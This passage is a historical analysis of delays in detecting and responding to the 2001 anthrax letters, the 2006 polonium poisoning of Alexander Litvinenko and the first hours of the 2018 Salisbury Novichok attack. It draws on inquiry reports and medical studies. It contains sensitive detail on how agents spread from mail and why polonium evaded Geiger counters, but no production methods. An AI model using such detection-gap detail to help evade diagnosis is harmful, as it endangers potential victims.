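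But the evidence that postal workers had stayed healthy was weaker than it looked, because it came from Florida and New York, while the letters had entered the mail in New Jersey, through the Trenton sorting centre. Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues (2002), in *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001*, later found that the illnesses there began in two clusters, each after contaminated letters passed through the centre. The two New Jersey postal workers who saw doctors about their skin in late September were very likely part of the earlier cluster. If either doctor had recognised anthrax, officials would have known, before the letters to the senators were posted on 9 October, that sealed letters could infect people who handled them. That might not have changed the advice about inhalation anthrax, since the CDC had already allowed for skin cases, but it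 would have given New Jersey a reason to test the centre.

It seemed obvious to postal staff who worked beside the sorting machines that mail could leak. The machines squeeze letters repeatedly at high speed and fill with paper dust, and staff routinely cleaned them with compressed air. But postal managers told GAO that they had trouble explaining their operations to CDC officials who were unfamiliar with them.

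Since 1999, the Postal Service had told managers to isolate a suspicious letter and quickly evacuate the affected building. These instructions did not help at Trenton or at the Brentwood sorting centre in Washington, because they applied only when someone found a suspicious letter or spilled powder, and nobody found either there.

Malecki's department in Florida had no better information about leaking letters, but on 12 October it offered antibiotics to the 32 postal workers most likely to have handled the publisher's mail. Tests of the local post office began the same day, gave preliminary positive results on 13 October and confirmed contamination on 15 October. Malecki told GAO that the only risk in acting at once was that someone might accuse her department of wasting public money. No Florida postal worker developed anthrax.

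New Jersey's state epidemiologist did not learn about the Florida antibiotics or the early test results until he read a CDC publication a year later. He told GAO that if New Jersey had known, it would very likely have started testing the Trenton centre immediately, and might have urged closing it and offering antibiotics to the staff most at risk. Without that information, he told employees there on 15 October that the chance of catching anthrax from an unopened envelope was "infinitesimal".

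### The Capitol and Brentwood, 12 to 22 October

Brentwood handled all the mail for Capitol Hill and had about 2,500 staff. Dewan, Fry and colleagues (2002), in *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001*, found that the letters to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy passed through a single sorting machine there shortly after seven in the morning on Friday 12 October. Staff cleaned the machine with compressed air soon afterwards, as they did at the end of every shift, and nobody noticed anything unusual.

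On Monday 15 October, one of Daschle's staff opened his letter in the Hart Senate Office Building and released a burst of powder. A note in the envelope identified the powder as anthrax, and a quick test was positive. The Capitol's Attending Physician offered antibiotics that day to the people most directly exposed. On his advice, the Hart Building closed in stages the next day.

Postal managers realised at once that the letter had come through Brentwood, according to *U.S. Postal Service* (Ungar and Rhodes, 2003), GAO testimony to Congress. The managers kept the building open after consulting the CDC and the city's health department, which did not consider the staff at risk. The four Brentwood workers who developed inhalation anthrax all began to feel ill on Tuesday 16 October.

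On 17 October, after the Senate mailroom tested positive, the Postal Service arranged tests at Brentwood, although the CDC saw no need for them. It says that it also asked for nasal swabs and medication for staff before the building closed, and that health officials said neither was necessary.

Two quick tests at Brentwood on 18 October came back negative. They used hand-held kits that the CDC considers unreliable for anthrax, but the results reassured people. That evening a contractor took more samples for a laboratory to culture, which takes days. The Postmaster General also held a press conference inside the building that day and assured workers that they were not at risk of inhalation anthrax. Meanwhile, the CDC confirmed skin anthrax in a New Jersey letter carrier, and the Postal Service closed the Trenton mail facility within hours. State health officials had asked for the closure so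 that the building could be tested, though the CDC had not initially recommended it. Ungar and Rhodes could not explain in 2003 why Brentwood, which had handled the same letter, was not treated the same way.

A 55-year-old Brentwood worker went to his doctor on 18 October with a fever and a cough. The doctor diagnosed a viral illness and sent him home without a chest X-ray or antibiotics.

Late on 19 October, a hospital in Virginia admitted another Brentwood worker with suspected inhalation anthrax. A CDC team visited the building the next day. Postal officials say the team told them there was no reason to close it unless a case of inhalation anthrax was confirmed. The CDC had some reason to hesitate, because the patient worked in a part of Brentwood where the letter had not gone and also had a job at a mail facility in Maryland. During the visit, the plant manager walked through the building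 with a CDC doctor who wore no protective equipment, and wrongly concluded from this that the building was safe.

Confirmation came on the morning of Sunday 21 October. The Postal Service closed the mail-processing floor, and health officials began handing out antibiotics that afternoon. The 55-year-old man reached an emergency department the same day, struggling to breathe, and died there. A 47-year-old colleague had gone to another emergency department early that morning, vomiting and sweating heavily. Doctors initially read his chest X-ray as normal, gave him fluids and discharged him. He returned on 22 October and died within six hours. The building is now named after the two men, Thomas Morris Jr. and Joseph Curseen Jr. The Postal Service learned on 22 October that the laboratory samples from 18 October were positive.

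The contrast with the Capitol caused lasting anger. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) reports that the CDC had to explain why mostly white congressional staff got antibiotics while mostly black postal workers did not. GAO attributes the difference to the circumstances and who was in charge. The Attending Physician had visible powder and a positive test, whereas the Postal Service had neither and was following the CDC's advice. This explains why the Capitol acted first, but not why Brentwood had to wait for a confirmed case. By then, its managers had known for six days that the letter had passed through, and Florida had already offered antibiotics to postal workers on much less evidence.

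### The Canadian letter experiments

Researchers in Canada may have had some of the missing knowledge. On 30 January 2001, a hoax anthrax letter closed a government office building in Ottawa. Scientists at a military laboratory in Alberta searched the literature to find out how dangerous a real letter would have been, found essentially nothing, and ran their own experiments. In a mock office and mail room, they opened envelopes containing spores of a harmless bacterium and measured how the spores spread. Their report (Defence Research Establishment Suffield, 2001) is dated September 2001, the month in which someone mailed the first real letters.

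The researchers had expected an opened letter to release little into the air. In Bioterrorism Watch's *Winds of war*, the laboratory's chief scientist, Kent Harding, says they expected the danger to the person opening the envelope but were surprised by how fast and how far the release spread around the room. Other people in an office would also have been at risk.

This supported giving antibiotics to a wide group of people on Capitol Hill, but the mistake at Brentwood concerned letters that nobody had opened. Harding says his team noticed spores escaping from ordinary sealed envelopes. They never measured how many and mentioned it only as an anecdote, so there was no figure for a health official or an AI model to look up. William Patrick, a government expert on germ warfare, had warned in a 1999 report that anthrax in a letter could easily contaminate an office, but he too was considering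 a letter that someone opened.

The Canadian report reached the CDC's e-mail system before Brentwood closed, but it went unread among a flood of other messages. Bill Kournikakis, who led the experiments, told Altman and Kolata that he sent it in early October, when American investigators linked anthrax to the mail. Officials learned of the study through other channels about three weeks later. *Terrorism*, a short online news item (Cole, 2002), says that a few people in the US government had heard of the work earlier but that the CDC did not hear of it until November. The two accounts are consistent if Kournikakis sent the report between 10 and 12 October. Either way, nobody at the CDC used the study when deciding what to do about Brentwood.

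Cole also writes that the experiments showed one letter could contaminate many sorting machines. This is probably a mistake, since neither the official abstract nor Harding's description mentions sorting machines. The claim makes the study sound more like a prediction of what happened at Brentwood than it was.

According to Bioterrorism Watch, it is impossible to say whether the report could have saved anyone. The report would have cast doubt on the belief that spores do not float easily, and a CDC scientist who read it and telephoned Alberta might have heard about the sealed envelopes, but someone would have had to ask the right question within a few days. The danger from opened letters was known, but that knowledge did not get through. The danger from sealed letters was mostly unknown, and only a hint of it failed to get through.

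### Whether the FBI kept the letters from the CDC

The FBI controlled the letters, which were the most valuable evidence in October. After the Daschle letter, the Hart Building was a crime scene. *Collaboration Between Public Health and Law Enforcement* says the role of public health there was mainly to manage the consequences and give the FBI technical help. An Army laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland analysed the powder.

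*The Anthrax Fumble*, an article in The Nation, accused the FBI of shutting the CDC out. Mitchell Cohen, the CDC's liaison to the FBI, told the magazine that he saw only photographs of the NBC letter. Jeffrey Koplan, the CDC's director, wrote to a senator that no CDC staff had gone to the Army laboratory to watch the tests. Julie Gerberding, another senior CDC scientist, told the senator's staff that the CDC should have seen the anthrax before making predictions about public health. The article argued that with direct access, the CDC could have foreseen the illnesses at Brentwood and acted sooner. The FBI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

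However, an FBI official testified to Congress on 30 October 2001 that liaisons from the CDC and the Postal Inspection Service worked inside FBI headquarters and that all information passed freely between the agencies. Both liaisons told GAO they generally got information promptly. The CDC's liaison was on the 15 October call in which an Army scientist first described the powder, and passed the description to colleagues in the early hours of the next day. Cohen himself told The Nation that on 16 October the Army scientists said the powder easily became airborne. They still predicted it would not spread far, because the FBI had told them the letter was well sealed.

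Information sharing got worse later that week. On 19 October the Army laboratory briefed the FBI on how fine the spores were, with nobody from the CDC or the Postal Service present. The CDC asked for this information the same day. The FBI says it provided the information on 22 October, but the CDC's liaison says 24 October, and GAO could not determine which date was right because few people had kept records. Both dates were too late to protect workers at Brentwood. On 23 October the FBI learned that the envelopes' paper was porous enough to let some spores through.

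The accusation is partly right. The CDC never handled the letters and did not get an important result when it asked for it. But it knew by 16 October that the powder floated easily, and it continued to advise that postal workers were safe. The CDC told GAO that it would probably have made different decisions in some places if it had known more about the powder, and also if it had better understood the significance of what it had been told. Seeing the letters might have helped it understand. It is just as likely that a CDC scientist who saw the powder and a sealed envelope would have agreed with the Army scientists, who had studied both and expected little spread.

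Henry Pankey, the Postal Service's vice president for emergency preparedness, wrote to GAO in July 2004 that the Postal Service would have made "some different decisions" with the medical and scientific knowledge it had by then. He also wrote that GAO had found the original decisions appropriate, but GAO replied that it had not reached that conclusion. A science director at the CDC's institute for occupational safety had told Congress in 2002 that the agency "did not know what we did not know". GAO's main criticism was that officials had passed on their inferences without saying how uncertain they were, so postal managers had no reason to take more precautions than officials advised.

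### What the delay cost

Closing Brentwood on 15 October, the day the Daschle letter was opened, would not by itself have prevented the four inhalation cases, because the workers had probably inhaled the spores over the preceding three days. Antibiotics that day might have stopped or weakened some of the infections, but they would have had only a day to act before the workers fell ill on 16 October.

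A warning to doctors would probably have made more difference. The two Brentwood workers who survived reached hospital on 19 and 20 October. Doctors there scanned their chests, cultured their blood and treated them with several antibiotics. The 55-year-old man who died had seen a doctor on 18 October, before either survivor reached hospital. He also had diabetes and a chronic inflammatory disease, so treatment that day might still have failed. The 47-year-old man's first visit to an emergency department, the day before he died, was a second missed opportunity.

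Doctors are generally unlikely to consider anthrax without a warning that it is present in the community, as Henry Masur, the NIH Clinical Center's chief of critical care, said in a press release from the center that November. By 18 October, Washington had been following the Daschle letter on the news for three days. But the mistake about exposure led to a mistake about diagnosis, because doctors had no reason to connect the letter with a postal worker who had a cough. That same day, the Postmaster General was telling the public there was no connection.

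Most clinical guidance reached doctors. Florida notified all its hospitals, tried to fax a letter to every licensed doctor in the state and made doctors available to answer questions through a website. The CDC had sent out an alert with information on anthrax on 2 October, and it later distributed case descriptions and advice on diagnosis and treatment through its weekly bulletin and its Health Alert Network. *Index Case of Fatal Inhalational Anthrax Due to Bioterrorism* (Bush, Abrams and colleagues, 2001), published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in November, described Stevens' illness. But Altman and Kolata describe jammed telephone lines at the CDC and a long public silence early on, which self-appointed experts filled.

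Once doctors knew that postal workers were at risk, a wrong diagnosis did less damage. On 24 October a 59-year-old man who sorted mail for the State Department went to an emergency room with a fever. His chest X-ray looked normal at first. The doctors thought he had a virus and sent him home, much as other doctors had done with the two men who died, but they also took a blood culture and prescribed ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that works against anthrax. Bacteria grew in the culture after 17 hours, and the man survived.

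Health officials gave antibiotics to everybody at Brentwood because they could not tell who needed them. Dewan and colleagues report that all 3,110 nasal swabs from staff and visitors were negative, and that two of the four patients were not in the building when the machine sorted the letters. They think the drugs probably prevented many more cases. The two women who died later, in New York and Connecticut, were harder to protect because neither worked for the Postal Service. Investigators suspected they were infected by mail that had picked up spores from the original letters.

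By the time of the Connecticut death in November, health officials had changed their approach. They recommended antibiotics for workers at the regional sorting centre as soon as they had diagnosed the patient, although early tests of the building were negative. Later tests found anthrax there. *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001* (Williams, Noviello and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 100 of the workers. Ninety-four had collected the drugs, but only 68 had started taking them, and 21 of those had already stopped. Some gave the negative test results as their reason.

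## The polonium poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko, 2006

Alexander Litvinenko, a former officer of Russia's security service, the FSB, fell ill in London on the night of 1 November 2006 and died in hospital three weeks later. He had swallowed polonium-210, a radioactive metal. The Litvinenko Inquiry's *Report into the death of Alexander Litvinenko* (2016) concluded that two Russians, Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun, poisoned him at a meeting in the Millennium Hotel on 1 November. Both men denied it.

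The police learned that the poison was polonium between about 3 and 5 p.m. on 23 November, and Litvinenko died that evening. One of his doctors had suspected radiation by 15 November, but the hospital checked for it with a Geiger counter, which cannot detect polonium inside a person, and then began to consider another poison instead. British laboratories had the knowledge and equipment to correct this mistake, but nobody sent them a sample for another six days.

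### From a stomach upset to bone marrow failure

Litvinenko ate a good dinner with his wife, Marina, on 1 November. In the early hours he began vomiting and could not stop. The next night Marina called an ambulance. The crew thought he had a bug or flu and advised him to stay at home. By the afternoon of 3 November he was in pain and had bloody diarrhoea, and a second ambulance took him to Barnet Hospital, where doctors diagnosed gastroenteritis with mild dehydration.

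Their diagnosis was reasonable, because early polonium poisoning looks like many infections and chemical poisonings. A stool test then found *Clostridium difficile* toxin, produced by a common gut bacterium, which seemed to explain the diarrhoea. On 4 November the doctors started him on ciprofloxacin, the antibiotic that had worked against anthrax in 2001.

The blood tests were harder to explain. When he arrived, his platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, were normal and his white cells were high. Within a few days both had fallen well below normal. The doctors first suspected a reaction to his medication. The early rise in white cells would on its own have suggested an infection, but the scientists who later worked out his radiation dose saw it as a sign that he had swallowed the polonium on 1 November.

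Litvinenko and his wife, Marina, suspected poisoning from the first days. Around 9 November she asked his consultant, Dean Creer, whether someone could have poisoned him. She said he was normally very fit and knew dangerous people, who had poisoned a friend of the couple. Creer replied that the symptoms were common and deliberate poisoning was unlikely. It would have been unlikely in almost any other patient with diarrhoea, but the hospital had admitted Litvinenko under the new name he had taken in Britain, so at first the staff did not know why he might be an exception.

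Andres Virchis, a consultant haematologist, took over on 13 November. He knew of Marina's fears and thought that neither gastroenteritis nor a reaction to ciprofloxacin fitted what he saw. He consulted the poisons unit at Guy's Hospital. Litvinenko also reminded him of a leukaemia patient who had been prepared for a bone marrow transplant with intensive chemotherapy and whole-body radiation. Those treatments deliberately destroy the marrow, and haematologists know their effects well. Virchis recognised an unfamiliar poisoning from his ordinary work, much as Ishimatsu had recognised sarin's effects in Tokyo from his pesticide patients.

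The clinical notes record a plan to ask the radiology department to "check radioactive sources of poisoning". On 15 November a Geiger counter detected no radioactive emissions.

### Why the Geiger counter found nothing

Radioactive substances give off three main kinds of radiation. Gamma rays are similar to X-rays but have higher energy, and they pass through the body. Beta particles are electrons and can get through some tissue. Alpha particles are helium nuclei, which are much heavier. According to *The case of the murdered Russian spy in London*, a December 2006 article for the British defence think tank RUSI, alpha particles travel a few centimetres in air, and a sheet of paper or the dead outer layer of the skin blocks them.

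Polonium-210 emits alpha particles. It does little harm outside the body, but once someone swallows it, the particles release all their energy within a few cell widths. John Harrison, a radiation scientist who gave evidence to the Litvinenko Inquiry, compared them to atomic bullets that kill individual cells. When enough cells die, organs fail. The particles do not reach the skin from inside the body, so a detector held against the patient cannot register them.

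Some alpha emitters also produce enough gamma rays to reveal them, but polonium-210 produces very few. The University of Oldenburg's *Polonium-210 as a "radiotoxin"* reports that 0.0012% of its decays, or about one in 80,000, produce a gamma ray. That was too few for the Geiger counter to pick out from the natural background.

The negative reading was therefore good evidence against most radioactive poisons but no evidence against polonium. To find an alpha emitter inside a living person, a laboratory tests what the body excretes, usually urine. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, later did this less than two days after receiving the first samples. If Barnet Hospital had sent urine there on 15 November and the tests had taken the same time, the doctors would have had an answer by the 17th.

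Virchis's team lacked one fact about how to test for radiation, which any specialist in internal contamination could have given them by telephone. The team doesn't deserve much blame for this. *Diagnosis and treatment of polonium poisoning* (2009), a medical review, describes early vomiting followed by hair loss and bone marrow failure as typical of radiation sickness, but calls the diagnosis very difficult when nobody knows that the patient was exposed to polonium. Doctors had missed radiation sickness before, including at Goiânia in 1987, and one of the doctors at Barnet had at least considered it.

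### The thallium diagnosis

Thallium is a toxic heavy metal, well known for its use in murders, that makes the hair fall out and damages the nerves. Litvinenko had begun to lose his hair a few days after entering hospital. On 16 November Ivan House of the Guy's poisons unit told Virchis that preliminary results pointed to thallium and that the hospital should treat Litvinenko for it. That evening the staff gave him Prussian blue, a pigment that binds thallium in the gut and carries it out of the body.

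Virchis had also found that the bone marrow contained no recognisable normal blood-forming cells. He thought only a transplant could restore it, and late on 17 November Litvinenko moved to University College Hospital (UCH) in central London, where one might be possible. Litvinenko told the staff there that he had felt much better since starting Prussian blue. The improvement was probably a coincidence, but it made the thallium diagnosis seem better supported than it was.

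John Henry, a well-known toxicologist with an interest in rare poisons, also supported the thallium diagnosis after examining Litvinenko on 18 November. His opinion carried weight, but it was less independent than it seemed, because Alex Goldfarb, a friend of Litvinenko, had telephoned him the day before and told him that the poison was thallium.

Within days, Amit Nathwani, the consultant haematologist at UCH, began to doubt the thallium diagnosis. By 20 November he had noticed that the thallium in Litvinenko's blood was above normal but below the level that poisons people. Litvinenko also lacked the significant nerve damage expected from thallium, and thallium did not explain the complete failure of his bone marrow. Nathwani's registrar raised these objections with a colleague at Guy's, who advised continuing Prussian blue for now but looking for other causes. On 21 November Paul Dargan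 of the poisons unit confirmed that its doctors did not think this was thallium poisoning. UCH stopped the Prussian blue the next day.

Later accounts disagree about how firmly the doctors believed in thallium. Chemistry World's 2016 report on the Inquiry said that they diagnosed it on 16 November with Henry's backing. *Murder most mysterious* (Jones, 2006), a Nature News article published four days after Litvinenko's death, reported that it was mainly the press that suspected thallium and that the hospital treating him had called it unlikely. Each account is right about a different part of the week, because the Inquiry's evidence shows that thallium was a working diagnosis from 16 November, that Henry endorsed it on the 18th, and that the UCH doctors had largely lost faith in it by the time reporters were asking.

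The treatment probably did him no harm, but the mistake lost the doctors time. Between 16 and 20 November they had an explanation that accounted for the hair loss and had no strong reason to reconsider radiation. Nick Bateman, a director of Britain's National Poisons Information Service, told Jones that a doctor who suspected thallium could look it up in TOXBASE, see that it usually causes nerve problems and perhaps rule it out. Doctors could use the database to check a theory, but someone had to think of polonium or radiation first. Bateman said that you could do 10 million tests and still miss the right toxin, and that only a close study of the symptoms would narrow down the possibilities.

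### Who sent for the nuclear scientists

On 21 November several people suggested radiation at nearly the same time. Nathwani recalled that the pharmacist at UCH and the doctors at Guy's said someone might have used a radioactive substance or a chemotherapy drug. Dargan advised him to look into radioactive substances and gave him contact details for AWE.

After visiting Litvinenko again, Henry told television reporters outside the hospital that the poison was radioactive thallium. He was wrong about the element but right that it was radioactive. A detective, Mike Jolly, saw the interview and suggested to Detective Superintendent Clive Timmons that they check for radioactivity. The police sent blood and urine samples to AWE, where they arrived early that evening.

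The Inquiry heard at its opening that "an inspired hunch" by the police had brought in the scientists, according to The Moscow Times' *Litvinenko's Autopsy Most Dangerous Ever Conducted* (2015). Pennington's *After Polonium*, in the London Review of Books, instead traces the decision to Henry's interview. The evidence fits Pennington's version better, since Jolly was following up something a toxicologist had said on television. But Nathwani got AWE's details from Guy's on the same day, and the Inquiry does not establish which conversation came first. The samples would probably have reached AWE within a day or so even if Jolly had not been watching.

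Pennington also writes that radiation did not emerge as a likely cause until two days before the death. That is correct, but someone treating Litvinenko had suggested radioactive poisoning by 15 November. The UCH doctors believed the idea was new on the 21st, which suggests that Virchis's suspicion was not passed on when Litvinenko moved between hospitals, or was passed on with the negative reading that seemed to rule it out.

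### What gamma and alpha spectroscopy showed

AWE began with gamma spectroscopy, which sorts gamma rays by energy. Every gamma-emitting substance emits rays at its own set of energies, so a peak in the results can identify it. The method is quick because it needs little chemical preparation, and it can detect many substances at once, which suited a case where nobody knew what to look for. Litvinenko's urine showed a small peak at 803 kiloelectronvolts, the energy of a gamma ray that polonium-210 rarely emits.

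On 22 November police officers, forensic scientists, AWE staff and Nicholas Gent, a scientist from the government's Porton Down site, met to discuss the results. Timmons had asked for what he called a "living post mortem", a review of everything that might be causing the illness, and Gent presented five possible causes. One was a source of radiation inside the body, which matched the peak. Those present nevertheless judged this unlikely and thought the plastic sample bottle had produced the polonium reading. They asked for a litre of fresh urine to settle the matter.

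Their caution is understandable, since a single faint peak could easily have been an artefact. But it delayed them by about a day, because the new sample did not reach AWE until the early afternoon of 23 November.

This time AWE used alpha spectroscopy, which measures the energy of alpha particles. Nearly every decay of polonium-210 produces an alpha particle of the same energy, so the alpha signal is tens of thousands of times more plentiful than the gamma signal. Urine blocks alpha particles almost as well as flesh does, so chemists must first separate the polonium and deposit it in a very thin layer. Harrison, Smith and colleagues describe in *Collateral contamination concomitant to the polonium-210 poisoning of Mr Alexander Litvinenko* how the Health Protection Agency, then Britain's public health body for such incidents, later tested urine from hundreds of other people this way. Its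 chemists collected the polonium on a silver disc and typically counted the particles overnight. They also added a known quantity of a different form of polonium at the start to measure how much was lost during the process. Each sample took two to three days.

AWE had its result in a few hours. Litvinenko's urine contained about a billion times the normal background level of polonium, so a short radiation count was probably enough.

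A widely repeated story credits the identification to a scientist who had worked on Britain's early atomic bomb programme, which used polonium. He supposedly overheard colleagues discussing the small peak and recognised it at once. The Inquiry's account of the illness and the tests does not mention him, but it is brief and leaves out most of the AWE staff, so he may well exist. The people at the 22 November meeting already knew that the peak matched polonium, and the delay came from their not believing it. The scientist may have made that match overnight, before the meeting, or he may have spoken up afterwards and helped to persuade them. RUSI reports that someone spoke to the Health Protection Agency's director on the evening of 22 November, almost a day before the agency was fully informed, which suggests that officials were taking polonium seriously before the second test.

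Litvinenko's heart stopped twice on the night of 21 November. He had lost consciousness by the 23rd and never learned what had poisoned him. His heart stopped for the last time at 8.51 p.m. that day, a few hours after the police had the result.

### Whether an earlier answer would have saved him

*The polonium-210 poisoning of Mr Alexander Litvinenko* (Harrison, Fell and colleagues, 2017) uses the polonium measured in his body to estimate the radiation dose to his organs. After his death, scientists measured polonium in samples of his kidneys, liver, spleen and lungs, and later in other tissues. The concentration was highest in the kidneys and lowest in the lungs, which showed that he had swallowed nearly all of the polonium. The team then used what is known about how polonium moves through the body to estimate how much he had taken in, and calculated the dose to each organ over the three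 weeks before he died. Finally, they compared those doses with the doses of alpha radiation that cause irreversible damage when spread over time.

The team concluded that death was inevitable. The radiation had destroyed his bone marrow and badly damaged his kidneys and liver, and the transplant Virchis had hoped for would have replaced only the marrow. The estimate of how much polonium he swallowed is based on the assumption that a tenth of it passed into his blood, and a later blood sample pointed to a slightly lower total. These uncertainties have little effect on the conclusion, because the team could directly measure the polonium in his organs.

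Litvinenko's treatment would have had to begin before anyone could have known he needed it. *Selected Political Criminal Poisonings in the Years 1978–2020*, a 2022 review, lists the treatment as emptying the stomach within an hour of swallowing polonium, followed by supportive care and chelation, in which a drug binds the metal so that the body can excrete it. Litvinenko still felt well an hour after the poisoning and ate a normal dinner that evening.

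The best evidence on chelation comes from two other people contaminated with polonium, whom Russian doctors treated in December 2006. Russia gave their test results to the Inquiry, and Harrison, Smith and colleagues reanalysed them. During nearly four weeks of injections of the chelating drug Unithiol, the more contaminated patient, whom they call X, excreted about 15 times as much polonium in urine as expected and four times as much in faeces. But the treatment prevented less than 10% of the total radiation dose, and probably nearer 5%, mainly because it started on 2 December, at least a month after the contamination, when the organs had already received about half their dose.

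Starting treatment on 3 November would have worked better than that, and starting on 15 November somewhat better. But X had taken in roughly a thousandth as much polonium as Litvinenko. Nathaniel Cary, one of the pathologists who examined the body, told the Inquiry that Litvinenko's intake was far beyond what anyone was known to survive. A drug would have had to remove most of the polonium within days. When Jones asked whether anything could be done for a person with polonium poisoning, Bateman answered, "No. Nothing." That was right for Litvinenko, but it is too pessimistic for somebody with a small intake and an early diagnosis.

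Identifying the poison in October might have made a difference, because Litvinenko's hair later showed that he had already taken in some polonium that month. At Barnet, a friend had shaved his head because the loose hair was uncomfortable. A bag of the hair went with him to UCH, where a nurse later gave it to the police. In January 2007 scientists laid a strand on a plastic sheet that records alpha particles and left it there for a day. Chemistry World reports that the strand had two separate bands of contamination. One ran from the root to about two millimetres up the hair and came from the poisoning on 1 November. The other, further up, had about a hundredth of the activity. Based on the rate of hair growth, most of the experts dated this earlier intake to between 18 and 23 October, while one put it between 14 and 18 October.

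Somebody had probably tried to poison Litvinenko before. He had met Lugovoy and Kovtun on 16 October and vomited that evening, but the experts warned against treating the vomiting as proof of the date, since a dose that small might not have caused it. Harrison, Fell and colleagues thought it possible that the October intake alone would have killed him over months or years, mainly through kidney damage. Chelation might have changed the outcome for him only at that stage. More importantly, a diagnosis then would have warned him before the second meeting. But he recovered within a couple of days, and no doctor would have tested his urine for polonium after a single bout of vomiting.

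### Contamination across London

Polonium had been spreading through London for more than five weeks. People who handled it left traces in hotel rooms and on furniture and other things they touched, and Litvinenko's body fluids carried it into his home and two hospitals.

Once investigators knew they were looking for polonium, they could find it on surfaces fairly easily, because only a little air lay between the surface and an alpha detector. Such a detector cannot find polonium inside a person. AWE teams swabbed suspect surfaces and sent the swabs to their laboratory for confirmation. They had a good idea of where to start because Litvinenko had told the police in the early hours of 18 November about the men he had met and where. He had kept the meeting with Lugovoy and Kovtun from the press, hoping the two men would feel safe enough to return to London.

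Published counts of the sites differ because they measure different things. Chemistry World counts 56 scenes assessed over the whole operation. RUSI reported that by 13 December investigators had checked 26 venues and found some contamination at about 12. *Epidemiology of internal contamination with polonium-210 in the London incident, 2006* (2011), the main study of the people affected, counts 11 locations contaminated enough to pose a health risk to people who had been there. These locations included hotels, offices, a restaurant, the hospitals and the family home.

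Public health teams traced people connected with each of the 11 locations, judged who was at risk and asked those people to collect their urine for 24 hours. More than 700 UK residents took the test, and 139 showed signs of having taken in polonium. None had absorbed enough to make illness likely. Contamination was more common among staff and customers of a hotel bar, certain hotel service staff, and people who had lived in or visited the Litvinenko family home. In the hospitals, nurses were more likely to be contaminated than other staff who cared directly for Litvinenko, presumably because they had more contact with his body fluids.

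Harrison, Smith and colleagues give the doses for a slightly larger group of about 800 people in millisieverts, a unit that adjusts a radiation dose for the harm it is likely to do.

| Estimated dose | People |
|---|---|
| No evidence beyond natural polonium | The majority of about 800 |
| Below 1 millisievert | 86 |
| 1 to 10 millisieverts | 43 |
| Above 10 and up to 100 millisieverts | 8, mostly staff of one hotel |

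They estimate that the added risk of cancer is around 0.5% at 100 millisieverts, the top of the highest band. They regard doses of a few tens of millisieverts or less as no cause for concern.

Even the count of 139 may be a little high. Everyone's urine contains some polonium, because it occurs naturally in food, especially seafood, so the scientists had to set a threshold for suspecting contamination. A later review of natural levels found that in most countries, including Britain, at least 95% of people fall below that threshold. Up to 5% could therefore exceed it naturally, which would be as many as 40 among some 800 people. Some of the 86 people in the lowest band may have had no contact with the polonium that poisoned Litvinenko.

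The two people treated in Russia did worse. Harrison, Smith and colleagues estimate that X's dose could roughly double X's lifetime risk of dying of cancer, although that figure depends heavily on whether X swallowed or inhaled the polonium. The other, Y, took in about a tenth as much.

The agency also had to deal with a worried public. RUSI reports that the NHS telephone helpline took 3,806 calls about radiation between 25 November and 18 December. Only 27 callers needed referral for a radiation assessment, along with two people from other sources. When RUSI's article went to press, 21 of these 29 had clear results and six were waiting for theirs.

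Identifying the polonium on 17 November instead of 23 November would have let officials close the hotel bar and warn the nurses six days sooner. Judging by the doses, this would have prevented some contamination but probably no illness. The hospital staff were lucky, since they had been taking precautions against a stomach infection and did not know that Litvinenko's urine was radioactive.

The poison could well have been identified only after Litvinenko's death, or never. The police told the Inquiry that the usual toxicology tests after a death would not have found polonium. Without that identification, the bar would have stayed open, its staff would have kept cleaning contaminated surfaces, and Cary and his colleague Benjamin Swift would have carried out the post-mortem without knowing that the body was radioactive. As it was, they performed it on 1 December in protective suits, and Cary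 still called it one of the most dangerous post-mortems ever undertaken in the Western world.

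## The Salisbury nerve agent attack, March 2018

On the afternoon of 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal and his adult daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in the centre of Salisbury, a small city in southern England. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer whom Russia had imprisoned for spying and then released to Britain in a prisoner exchange in 2010. Before leaving home that day, both had touched a Novichok on the outside handle of his front door. Hughes concluded that Russian agents put it there, which the men he named and the Russian government deny. Both Skripals nearly died but survived.

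Responders suspected the right family of poisons fairly quickly. A police officer thought of organophosphates that evening, the doctors were considering them by the next day, and a blood test supported the suspicion about 36 hours after the collapse. Finding out where the poison was took much longer. Investigators did not test the door handle until 16 March, when a detective who had opened that door was already in intensive care.

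| Date and time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday 4 March, about 1:30 p.m. | The Skripals leave home for a pub and a restaurant |
| About 3:45 p.m. | They fall ill on the bench |
| About 5 p.m. | Ambulances take them to hospital as suspected opioid overdoses |
| Evening | Police and a doctor search Skripal's name online; a police officer suspects an organophosphate |
| Monday 5 March, about 2 a.m. | Police decide to enter Skripal's house |
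| Monday | Doctors consider organophosphates, and the hospital contacts Porton Down |
| Tuesday 6 March, about 4 a.m. | Tests point to blocked cholinesterase |
| Wednesday 7 March | Officials describe the risk to the public as low |
| Sunday 11 March | Officials advise some people to wash their clothes |
| Monday 12 March | The Prime Minister tells Parliament that the poison was a Novichok |
| Friday 16 March | Investigators find the heaviest contamination on the door handle |

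### Naloxone, then atropine by mistake

The Skripals were lucky that passers-by with medical training stopped to help. Helen Ord, an off-duty intensive care consultant, pushed Yulia's jaw forward to open her airway. Alison McCourt, then the British Army's chief nursing officer, was out with her family and went to help Sergei. Yulia was barely breathing and having seizures, and she had vomited and lost control of her bowels. Sergei was also vomiting, and was chanting words that nobody could understand.

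The paramedics saw pinpoint pupils and thought an opioid overdose was most likely. Hughes accepted that this was the obvious first idea. Salisbury had a serious opioid problem at the time, and overdoses were not unusual in that part of the city centre. Some of the signs fitted a nerve agent better, especially the seizures and the loss of bowel control. But lack of oxygen can also cause seizures, and vomiting is common in overdoses.

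The crews may already have read a description of nerve agent poisoning. In 2017 the regional ambulance service sent literature to all its staff about a new auto-injector containing atropine and pralidoxime, with a list of the common signs of poisoning. The literature included no warning that these patients could be mistaken for overdose cases. Hughes did not think that ambulance crews in general should have had more training before the attack, because they seemed so unlikely to meet such a case.

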